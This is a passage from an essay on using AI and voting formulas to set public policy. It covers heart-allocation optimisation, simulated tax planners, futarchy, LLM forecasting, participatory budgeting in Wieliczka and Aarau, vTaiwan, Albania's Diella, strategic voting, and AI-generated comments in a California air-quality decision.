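| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
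| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best achievable score | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The optimised policy scored within 5% of what a planner who knew every future donor and patient could have achieved. The most-years rule reached 92% of that score without using anyone's answers, so most of the improvement over current policy came from counting years of life rather than from asking people about their values. Using their answers did help particular groups. Compared with the most-years rule, the optimised policy raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from disadvantaged areas and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients, but yielded about a tenth of a year less life per heart.

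Some of these results depend on predictions that nobody can check directly, because no record shows how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The twenty-six people surveyed also came from academic communities and do not represent patients or the public. A larger and more representative survey could fix this without changing the method.

Heart allocation is an easier case than most of politics. A single system repeatedly allocates one scarce resource by a fixed rule, and the researchers could fit their predictions to about 60,000 past transplants and 120,000 waits for a heart. People broadly agree that all six outcomes matter, and the optimised policy did better than current policy on five of them. On these figures, only someone who cared overwhelmingly about how far hearts travel would prefer the current policy. The town's choice between A and B is harder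 because each policy is better on one outcome and worse on the other.

The simulation also replayed the past with the same donors and patients under every rule. A new rule might change how hospitals list or treat patients, but it would not change anyone's blood type. A road charge would change what drivers, shopkeepers and bus companies do, and nobody can replay a year in the town to find the best charge in hindsight.

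### Taxes in a simulated economy

This problem is a case of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that patterns in past data can break down when a government changes policy, because people change their behaviour in response. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tried to deal with it by having simulated taxpayers and a simulated government learn together.

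The simulated economy had four or ten workers, who moved around a grid, gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. Workers differed in how much they earned from building. A planner set income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Both the workers and the planner used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that raise its score. A worker's score rose with income after tax and fell with labour. The planner's score was either the sum of the workers' scores, with more weight on low earners, or equality multiplied by productivity.

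In a simpler economy where the best tax was already known, the planner found it. In the main economy with four workers, its taxes beat a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 8% on the first score and 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner's taxes still scored higher even though high earners learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports that in tests with people recruited online, an AI-designed tax balanced equality and productivity about as well as Saez's formula.

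The simulation could also reveal indirect effects. When the planner raised a tax that only the best builder paid, that builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income even though they did not pay the tax. A road charge could similarly affect a café whose staff and customers all arrive by bus but whose suppliers drive.

The results depended on the goal. Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on the sum of utilities, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of taxes also depends on workers responding only in ways the model allows. They could not, for instance, emigrate or hide income from the planner. Zheng and colleagues wrote that the results were not ready for use in real policy. In a later design, *LLM Economist* (2025), language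 models play workers with invented biographies. This makes behaviour more varied, but it is unclear whether real workers would behave the same way.

### A rule for sharing that players voted for

A planner needs a score to compare policies, and someone has to choose how much weight each goal gets in that score. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) avoided choosing weights by training a system at DeepMind to win votes.

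People played an investment game in groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10. Players decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and was then divided among the players according to a rule. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, so each player does best by keeping her coins and sharing in what the others contribute. If players instead get back 1.6 coins for each one they put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but the richest player stays ahead.

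The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. They used reinforcement learning to find a sharing rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players, then tested it on new groups of people. Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use for further rounds with real money at stake.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
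|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own returns | 57.2% |
| Decisions by people trained for about an hour and paid £2 per vote | 63.3% |

The winning rule rewarded players mainly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the third alternative in the table.

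The fourth rival shows how much depends on the model of behaviour. It was based on a model of purely self-interested players, which failed to predict what real people would do. When players started with unequal amounts, it paid mostly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group ended up with less.

These voters had tried both rules before they chose, so they did not need to trust a forecast or turn their values into numbers. The town could do the same by trying two charges for six months each and then voting. Koster and colleagues accept that maximising votes can let a majority neglect a minority, and they reject "AI government", in which machines make policy without human intervention.

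### Voting on values and betting on results

Long before these experiments, the American economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division of labour, with speculators in place of a computer model. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) describes this system, which he calls futarchy. Voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee how the country measures its welfare, and markets forecast which policies would raise it. Hanson argues that democracies often fail to combine what people know, while speculative markets do this well. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said he would change only how democracies estimate facts, not how they judge values.

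For the road charge, the council could define a welfare score that combines traffic and fairness. Traders would buy and sell one contract for policy A and another for policy B. Each contract pays £1 multiplied by the town's score in two years, but its trades count only if the council adopts that policy. If A's contract trades at 66p and B's at 62p, traders expect a higher score under A. The council would then adopt A and cancel all trades in B's contract. People who know something about local traffic can make money by correcting a wrong price, so they have a reason to share what they know.

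*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that the market for a rejected policy has to close, because the result traders were forecasting can never happen. If they badly undervalued B, nobody would lose money on the mistake and the town would never discover it.

Cancelling trades can also reward a trader for getting the worse option chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites work by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that a fully informed trader can profit this way in some markets of this type. Suppose A's price is correct at 66p, while B trades at 50p but is worth 62p. A trader who knows this can profit only if the council adopts B. She buys B until its price reaches 62p, then sells A until its price drops to 61p. If nobody trades after her, the council adopts B, she keeps her profit, and her sales of A cost her nothing because the council cancels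 them.

Prices can mislead even when every trader is honest. Suppose the council is free to ignore the market and would adopt A, the high charge, only when the local economy was booming. Traders would then expect a high score under A, but much of that score would be due to the boom. The council could avoid this problem by promising to follow the market, which would make its use of the forecast binding. Prices might also affect the results they forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that people can use a public forecast to coordinate their behaviour. Shopkeepers who saw a low price for B might leave before the charge began, helping to make the forecast come true.

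### Asking language models what a policy will do

Most towns couldn't attract enough traders to forecast the effects of a road charge, but they can ask a language model instead. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans for economic studies and asked them to predict the results. All the results came out after the models' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

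The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome varies from person to person. If residents' weekly car trips had a standard deviation of four, that error would be about a fifth of a trip. Always guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since their 80% ranges contained the real result about 80% of the time.

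This is strong evidence that AI can forecast the effects of many interventions, but it does not apply directly to a road charge on a whole town. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments, where researchers give something to some people and not to others while everything else stays much the same. A road charge affects everyone at once, and its results depend on how people's responses affect one another. The exceptions, a study of school phone bans and another of limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits, are closer to the town's problem.

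Simulating residents one by one may work less well. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none. Three small, older language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and actions. Their errors on individual answers were 24 to 26 percentage points, close to the 23 to 24 points of simple statistical models. But their errors on the effects of the messages were roughly 9 points, about twice the statistical models' 4. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that led the language models to best reproduce people's answers, errors on the effects grew in eight of nine cases.

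The models were worst at predicting what people did. Real participants' beliefs correlated only weakly with their actions (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in one model's basic simulations. A digital twin might therefore correctly predict that a resident cares about clean air, but wrongly predict that she will leave her car at home. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Vivalt asked much stronger models directly for the size of an effect, while Li and Ji calculated it from simulated individuals. A council should test its planned method on policies with known results, because a good match with survey answers would not be enough.

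Most work that uses language models to simulate behaviour is not calibrated against real-world data, according to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026). *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study with emergency planners, found that a simulation might still reveal problems with a plan even if its numbers were unreliable. For example, it might show parents driving towards a school that the plan tells everyone to leave. The planners complained that ordinary evacuation models leave out things like social ties and people's different roles, which language models could add. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that an untested simulation can do harm by misleading officials, even if it was built with good intentions.

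### Searching through billions of policies

Cheap forecasts also let a system consider far more policies than a council could list. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, started with 31 measures that members of the public had suggested against political manipulation with AI-generated media. These can be combined in 2³¹ ways, or just over two billion. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best combinations, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process, searched for those with the highest score on

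*α* × harm reduction − *β* × cost + *γ* × public rating.

The search selected a few cheap and popular measures when the three weights were equal, and many more measures when harm reduction had priority. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrote short stories about future harms as if the measures were in force, and a model trained to match public ratings judged how severe the harm still seemed. Barnett and colleagues stress that this method captures perceived rather than actual harm, and that the results should support policymakers, not replace them.

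RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a simpler search. A language model drafted a strategy against violent crime, criticised it from the viewpoints of various stakeholders, kept the changes that improved it and repeated the process. The result was more detailed than a draft from a single request, but RAND considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion.

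A wider search makes forecasting errors more dangerous. Suppose ten policies would all score 0.60 in practice, and each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 0.68 on average. With 1,000 policies it will be about 0.76, even though none of them is better. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. The problem is worst for untested policies, because there is little evidence to correct an optimistic forecast. The council can reduce it by adjusting uncertain forecasts towards the average, and by trying the highest-scoring policy in one district before adopting it across the town.

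### Missing goals, disputed forecasts and hidden values

The formula gives no weight to anything its designers leave out. Suppose the council left out trade in the town centre, on which policy A would score 0.2 and B 0.7. If trade gets a weight of 0.2, and the original weights on traffic and fairness shrink proportionally to 0.48 and 0.32, B wins by 0.64 to 0.57. A powerful search makes such gaps worse because it will choose a policy that does any amount of damage to an unlisted goal for a small gain on a listed one. Residents can help find missing goals if the council shows them the winning policy and asks what is wrong with it.

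Experts may also disagree about what a policy will do. If one traffic model gives A a score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.8, the choice of model decides the result under the first set of weights. Councillors need to know that the decision depends on a disputed forecast, and averaging the two scores would hide that. Taking values from residents and facts from experts can also produce a policy that most residents oppose, as in the discursive dilemma.

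Residents' stated goals may depend on predictions. A woman who says she values having fewer cars in the centre may care only because she thinks exhaust fumes are making her son's asthma worse. If a nearby factory is the main cause, a system that gives her fewer cars has not given her what she wants. Hanson's design in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* partly guards against this by requiring the definition of national welfare to consist mainly of outcomes that people want, though it can include actions they consider good or bad in themselves.

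Other value judgements are hidden in the measurements. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025), a critique of common beliefs about AI, gives the example of air-quality sensors, which someone has to decide whether to put in parks, beside main roads or near kindergartens, and at what height. For the road charge, that choice could determine which policy appears to clean the air. A fairness score is even more open to interpretation. It could compare what rich and poor drivers pay, either in pounds or as a share of their income, or count the people who can no longer afford to reach the centre.

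The scale used to score results can also change which policy wins. Suppose A would cut traffic by 18% and B by 10%. If the council gives a 20% cut the top score of 1, they get the original traffic scores of 0.9 and 0.5. If a designer instead reserves the top score for a 30% cut, those scores fall to 0.6 and 0.33. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B now wins by 0.52 to 0.48, although the forecasts and the residents' preferences are the same. The council can avoid this by asking residents to choose between actual results, such as an 18% cut in traffic and a 10% cut, as Zilberstein and colleagues did with years of life and transplant rates.

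### Rehak's critique of "apolitical optimization"

Rehak argues that such problems defeat the idea of using AI to find neutral solutions to political questions. An AI system can reduce breakdowns in a factory because hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method. To make "better" political decisions, it would first need a definition of "better", which people can settle on only through political negotiation. Expecting AI to produce an apolitical solution is therefore circular, because the system needs that political agreement before it can start. Rehak asks why a computer's finding that a car-free city is optimal would be any more objective than a politician saying the same, since people would immediately argue about the priorities in the model.

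This is right about any system that claims to avoid politics. Rehak also argues, less convincingly, that calculations about society give true predictions only if the future is exactly like the past. Forecasts about people can be useful without being exact. Vivalt's models, for example, predicted results that were made public only after the models' training data ended, and their predictions were much better than simple guesses.

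Defenders of optimisation can also accept that the goals are political and still use the formula before anyone has agreed on the weights. Suppose the council has a third option, policy C, which scores 0.4 on traffic and 0.6 on fairness. B beats it on both, so the council can drop C whatever weights people prefer. Between A and B, the system can report that A wins if traffic gets more than 5/9 of the weight and B wins if it gets less. It can also report how many residents prefer a weight on each side of that threshold, and how the threshold moves if A's traffic forecast is too high. Councillors would still have a political argument, but it would be about a published number. Rehak accepts something like this, saying that AI may help to calculate example scenarios as long as people choose the conditions.

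The answer works only for disagreements about how much each outcome matters. A driver may believe that the council has no right to charge people for using streets their taxes have already paid for, even if the charge would improve every outcome on the list. No weight on traffic or fairness can express that objection, so the council would have to answer it another way.

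## Where such outputs have been put into effect

Governments have so far given such systems very little power over policy. The clearest binding use is a formula that shares out small city budgets based on real votes, without predicting anything. Other systems advise politicians or handle paperwork. The table lists five cases, from the most delegation to the least.

| Case | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | What changed |
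|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Equal Shares, Wieliczka and Aarau | Residents' votes and the cost of each project | A list of projects to fund | The formula, within limits the city sets | The cities funded 30 and 17 projects |
| Emirates' legislative system (planned) | Laws and data on their effects | Proposed amendments | Officials | Nothing yet, as the system is still in development |
| vTaiwan | Participants' statements and votes | Recommendations | Ministries and parliament | New taxi rules, among others |
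| Team Mirai, Japan | Voters' questions and comments | Material for the party's programme | The party, then parliament | 11 seats in the lower house |
| Diella, Albania | Requests for documents, and tender data | Documents and processed data | Officials | Over 160,000 documents issued, but little clear effect on tenders |

### Sharing out a budget by formula

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects for part of a public budget and then vote on them. Polish law requires every major city to run such a scheme, and Poland has more than half of those in Europe, according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025). Most cities fund projects in order of votes until the money runs out, so a large bloc of like-minded voters can decide how the whole budget is spent.

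The Method of Equal Shares prevents this by giving each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Remove any project whose supporters cannot pay for it with the money they have left between them.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most support, and split its cost among its supporters as equally as possible. Supporters who have run out of money no longer count, and one who can pay only half as much as the others counts as half a vote.
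4. Repeat until no project is affordable.

Suppose 100 residents vote on how to spend £100,000 on projects that cost £20,000 each. Sixty of them vote for the same five road projects, and the other 40 vote for the same two playgrounds. If the projects with the most votes are funded first, all the money goes to roads.

Under Equal Shares, each resident controls £1,000. A road project costs each of its 60 supporters £333.33, so three projects use up their combined £60,000. The other 40 residents still have £40,000, which pays for both playgrounds at £500 per person for each playground.

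This result requires the 40 to agree with one another. If each had voted for a different £20,000 project, none could have paid for it with £1,000, and £40,000 would have gone unspent. To avoid this, cities usually recalculate with larger notional shares until the winning projects use up the real budget. Here, shares of about £1,667 would let the 60 spend the whole budget on their five road projects.

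### What Wieliczka and Aarau funded

Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, first used the method in April 2023, to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, report that 6,586 residents voted on 64 projects and that 30 won. Dividing the budget equally gave each voter about 151 złoty, and the recalculation raised this to 313. A project costing 100,000 złoty therefore needed at least 320 votes.

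The winning projects included new planting in the town's green areas and a flowering meadow beside a kindergarten in the village of Mietniów. A "green lesson" project in the same village lost because it cost 50,000 złoty and its supporters had only 49,998 left when its turn came. The organisers could show them exactly where the rest of their money had gone.

Equal Shares left 18% of voters without any project they had supported, while simple counting of the same ballots would have left 28%. The average voter got 1.61 of the projects they had voted for instead of 1.47, and the south of the municipality got projects it would otherwise have missed. About half of the voters had chosen only one project, which limited what any rule could do for them.

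These figures come from a team that included the method's inventors, and they rest on the doubtful assumption that residents would have proposed and voted for the same things under either rule. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* reports that officials in Aarau, a Swiss city that adopted the method two months later, told people in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. This gave proposers a reason to keep costs down.

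*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that residents of Aarau proposed 161 ideas, 33 of which reached the ballot. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects from a budget of 50,000 Swiss francs, while simple counting would have funded seven. Five districts got more projects than they would have under simple counting, and none got fewer.

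The most prominent loser was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, which would have taken 40% of the budget. About 34% of voters supported it. With the budget divided equally among voters, these supporters controlled about 34% of the money, so they could not have paid for the project even if they had bought nothing else. They could reasonably complain that it lost to less popular projects. But in surveys before and after the vote, Pournaras and colleagues found that voters preferred Equal Shares to simple counting and considered it fairer.

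*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) puts turnout at only about 1,800 of some 22,000 residents, and the budget came to little more than two francs per resident. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports that other places have since used the method, including Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland.

The two cities chose projects by calculation, with no further vote on the result. But the formula is short enough to check by hand, officials had already fixed the budget and approved the list of projects, and every preference used came from a ballot someone had cast. The method also suits dividing a budget better than answering a single question. The town in the earlier example could use it to share out the revenue from a road charge, but not to decide whether to have the charge.

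### vTaiwan and the Uber consultation

In Taiwan, online votes have shaped laws without deciding them. Volunteers from g0v, a civic technology group, built the consultation process vTaiwan with the government after the student protests of 2014. A year later, vTaiwan took up the case of Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences.

Participants posted statements and voted on them through Polis, software for finding points that opposing groups both accept. They divided at first into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both sides agreed with statements about passenger safety, insurance and better taxi services. The organisers took these statements to a live-streamed meeting with officials, Uber and taxi groups. In 2016 the government created a new class of taxi that passengers could book by app and that did not have to be yellow, though its drivers still needed a professional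 licence.

In 2018, Chris Horton reported in *MIT Technology Review* that vTaiwan had dealt with 26 cases, about 80% of which had led to government action. Supporters often cite this figure as proof of success. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, told Horton that its great weakness was that the government could ignore it. Ministries brought it few major questions after 2018.

The 80% figure cannot settle the argument, because "action" can mean a new law or a much smaller step, and nobody knows how many of the 21 cases the government would have acted on anyway. The questions were also mostly about the digital economy, where parties had fewer fixed positions than on issues such as pensions.

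Even the Uber consultation settled less than its admirers suggest. It helped produce rules that allowed app-based taxis, but agreement among the people who voted on Polis did not bind the company or end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in early 2017 after Taiwan raised its fines, and came back two months later by working with car-rental firms. The government restricted that arrangement in 2019.

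### Team Mirai

A political party can use similar tools without a ministry's invitation. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and came fifth of 56 candidates with more than 150,000 votes. Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026) attributes some of the attention he received to his heavy use of AI to engage voters. An AI likeness of Anno answered questions online, and software sorted voters' comments by theme so that the campaign could revise its programme.

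Anno founded Team Mirai ("Future Party") in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. In the lower-house election of February 2026, the party received 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of the total, according to Asia Times (2026). That gave it 11 of the 465 seats.

The party's programme also promoted government chatbots and self-driving buses, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), so votes for the party were not an endorsement of everything the software found. Showing how far voters' views had changed the programme would require comparing its successive drafts with the comments behind them.

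Team Mirai has little power to pass laws. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party won the same election overwhelmingly, and Team Mirai has too few lower house members to submit an ordinary bill alone, since a member needs the support of at least 20 others. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party plans to submit bills jointly with others, from the ruling or opposition camp, and to limit its candidates in the local elections of spring 2027. A proposal that begins as a voter's comment to Team Mirai therefore needs the support of the party, its partners and a majority in parliament to become law.

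### Albania's "minister" Diella

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the state's online services. The country's information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption.

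Diella is not legally a minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", and 39 opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decree. The court rejected their request in October 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

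Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises the reasons the court published in November. The court held that Diella is a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Using AI cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to public bodies, and the official who holds a power remains responsible for how it is used. The court also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a system whose data someone may have manipulated. Under the same principles, a council could consider a prediction of residents' views when setting a road charge, but it would have to decide the charge itself.

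Diella's practical role in tenders is modest, or at least hard to establish. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that after a year this role was still unclear and the project still in development. By then, prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over suspected bid-rigging. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, contrary to what the government had first suggested.

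Most of Diella's known work is clerical. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* transcribes a video message that the government released that month. The message gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 officially sealed documents since January 2025. Citizens can now describe what they need in ordinary language, and the system finds the service and helps prepare the document.

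Citizens' policy preferences do not enter this process. A person's request for a birth certificate does not tell the state how that person wants it to spend money. Tender data concern firms and their bids. Choosing among those firms is also the sort of particular decision that Rousseau left to the government, so even a fully automatic Diella would not be computing a general will.

### The Emirates' plan to revise laws with AI

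The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan for lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office to develop AI for drafting and revising legislation. Together with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC, the government published a white paper on the system in January 2026. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a "digital twin" at the centre of the system, meaning a live model of the country's laws rather than of a citizen. The model is supposed to track changes as they happen, connect laws to public services and the courts, simulate effects on the economy and society, and propose amendments.

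This would link evidence to lawmaking more closely than any of the other cases. If a licensing rule were delaying new businesses, for example, the system might detect the delay, draft a change and estimate its effects. Officials would still have to approve the change. Nandkeolyar reports in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos* that the plan treats AI as an assistant and leaves final decisions to people.

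On 20 November 2026, Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government was still developing the system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* describes a separate target, announced in April 2026, to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. That target covers how the government carries out its work and does not give the agents power to make law.

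The announced design also has no step for finding out what citizens want. WAM names data, the vision of the country's leadership and the values of its society as guides, but describes no survey, vote or prediction to establish what those values are. Data on the use of services might show that a rule causes trouble, but not what people would like instead. Citizens have few other ways to influence the result, because the Federal National Council only advises the government, and an electorate chosen by the rulers elects just half of its members.

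### What no government has yet done

No government appears to have predicted its citizens' preferences on a policy and then treated the prediction as the decision. Nor does any appear to have asked citizens to weigh their goals, used software to find the policy that best serves those goals, and enacted the result without a further decision by officials or voters. Corrected preferences have not been used to make binding decisions either.

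In the Emirates, the system's proposals could still become binding in practice if it produced hundreds of amendments a month and officials had time to do little more than sign them. Outsiders could better judge whether this was happening if the government published how many proposals officials rejected or rewrote, and how long they spent on each.

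## Who can steer the result

When officials approve most of what a system proposes, anyone who can change its proposals has some power over policy. Residents can change them by giving false answers, and almost no voting rule prevents this.

### Residents who misstate their rankings

Among the seven residents, the £3 charge beat no charge by 9 Borda points to 8, with £8 on 4. Four of the residents rank no charge first, £3 second and £8 last. If two of them falsely rank £8 second and £3 last, the £3 charge loses 2 points and the £8 charge gains 2. Their favourite, no charge, then wins with 8 points, against 7 for £3 and 6 for £8.

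Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that nearly every voting rule has this weakness. Their theorem covers rules that accept any rankings, always pick exactly one winner and allow at least three options to win. Every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking. In the example, a single false ranking ties no charge with £3 at 8 points, so one resident could change the result alone if the council settled ties in favour of no charge.

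Lying can also backfire. If all four residents rank the £3 charge last, it falls to 5 points, but the £8 charge rises to 8 points and ties with no charge. They might then get the charge they like least. To lie safely, they need to know how others will vote and work out the best response. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes the objection that voters usually lack the information and computing power to do this, and that for some rules the calculation is extremely hard.

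AI weakens this objection. A system that predicts everyone's ranking has the information a strategic voter needs, and with three options a phone could try all six rankings the voter might submit. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether language models can find profitable false rankings, but does not yet report how any model performs. The paper cites an experiment with more than 100,000 neural networks, which learned to manipulate the Borda count more easily than instant-runoff voting, a rule that repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

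The council could avoid the problem by asking each resident for an ideal charge and adopting the middle answer. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that nobody gains by lying under rules of this kind if everyone prefers charges closer to their own ideal. Suppose four residents want £0, two want £3 and one wants £8. The middle answer is £0, and the two who want £3 cannot raise it by answering £20. If the council used the average instead, honest answers would produce a charge of £2, and those two could raise it to £3 by each answering £6.50. The middle answer prevents this kind of manipulation when residents choose a single number, but not when they choose between packages of charges, exemptions and spending.

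People could still vote strategically if their preferences were inferred from their behaviour. Drivers who learn that the council treats parking records as evidence against the charge can park in the centre more often.

### Agents that argue harder

Residents who let AI agents argue for them can influence the result through the instructions they give those agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each interview one person and then speak for that person in a group. After each round of discussion, another AI system drafts or revises a joint policy.

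Their first 1,000 discussions, all with simulated people, produced written rules for swarms of AI agents. The groups agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore chose a task with unavoidable conflict, in which each group divided a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

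They ran 5,947 of these budget discussions, again with simulated people, and randomly varied how each agent behaved. They measured influence by comparing the budget a person wanted with the group's final budget. If someone wants to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on four equal shares, 20% of the money has moved to different priorities, so the similarity is 80 points out of 100.

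Agents gained influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their person's preferred figures. Exaggerated figures also helped, but less than accurate ones. Agents that spoke later in a round or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had less. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

A separate run of 6,000 discussions, using only Google's Gemini models, shows roughly how large these effects are. A group's final budget was 6.2 points closer to a person's wishes if that person had an agent in the group. Ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. At those rates, going from the shortest messages to the longest adds about 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative agent to the least adds about 3.1, each roughly half the effect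 of having an agent at all.

Residents who learned this would have a reason to make their agents long-winded and stubborn. If everyone did so, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussion would probably get worse. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but have not tested this. The council could also set a word limit, randomise the speaking order and give everyone the same model. Stubbornness is harder to regulate because some people really hold firmer views, and an agent that hid this would represent them badly.

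The researchers then recruited people in the United States, 746 of whom passed an attention check. Each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order, on randomly chosen topics in AI safety.

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Being represented | Gave an interview to an agent, which then joined the discussion | 6.9 |
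| Advising a single AI | Gave an interview to one system, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap between advising a single AI and taking part. On a measure of fairness, it closed 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented to taking part, so making an agent less cooperative, which gives it extra influence, also tends to please its owner. About 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

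"Taking part" meant being the only human in the discussion, so these results do not show how being represented by an agent compares with attending an ordinary public meeting. When the researchers asked about discussions with other people, participants split evenly between joining in themselves and sending an agent.

### Fake residents and planted text

An online survey that anyone can answer may collect answers from people who do not exist. If 42% of 2,000 real respondents support the £3 charge, 321 fake supporters are enough to create a majority. If the council then uses the survey to predict the views of the other 38,000 adults, the fake answers distort the estimate for the whole town.

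Something like this may have happened in Southern California in June 2025, when the regional air agency's board voted on fees for gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaign tools. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. The agency contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment.

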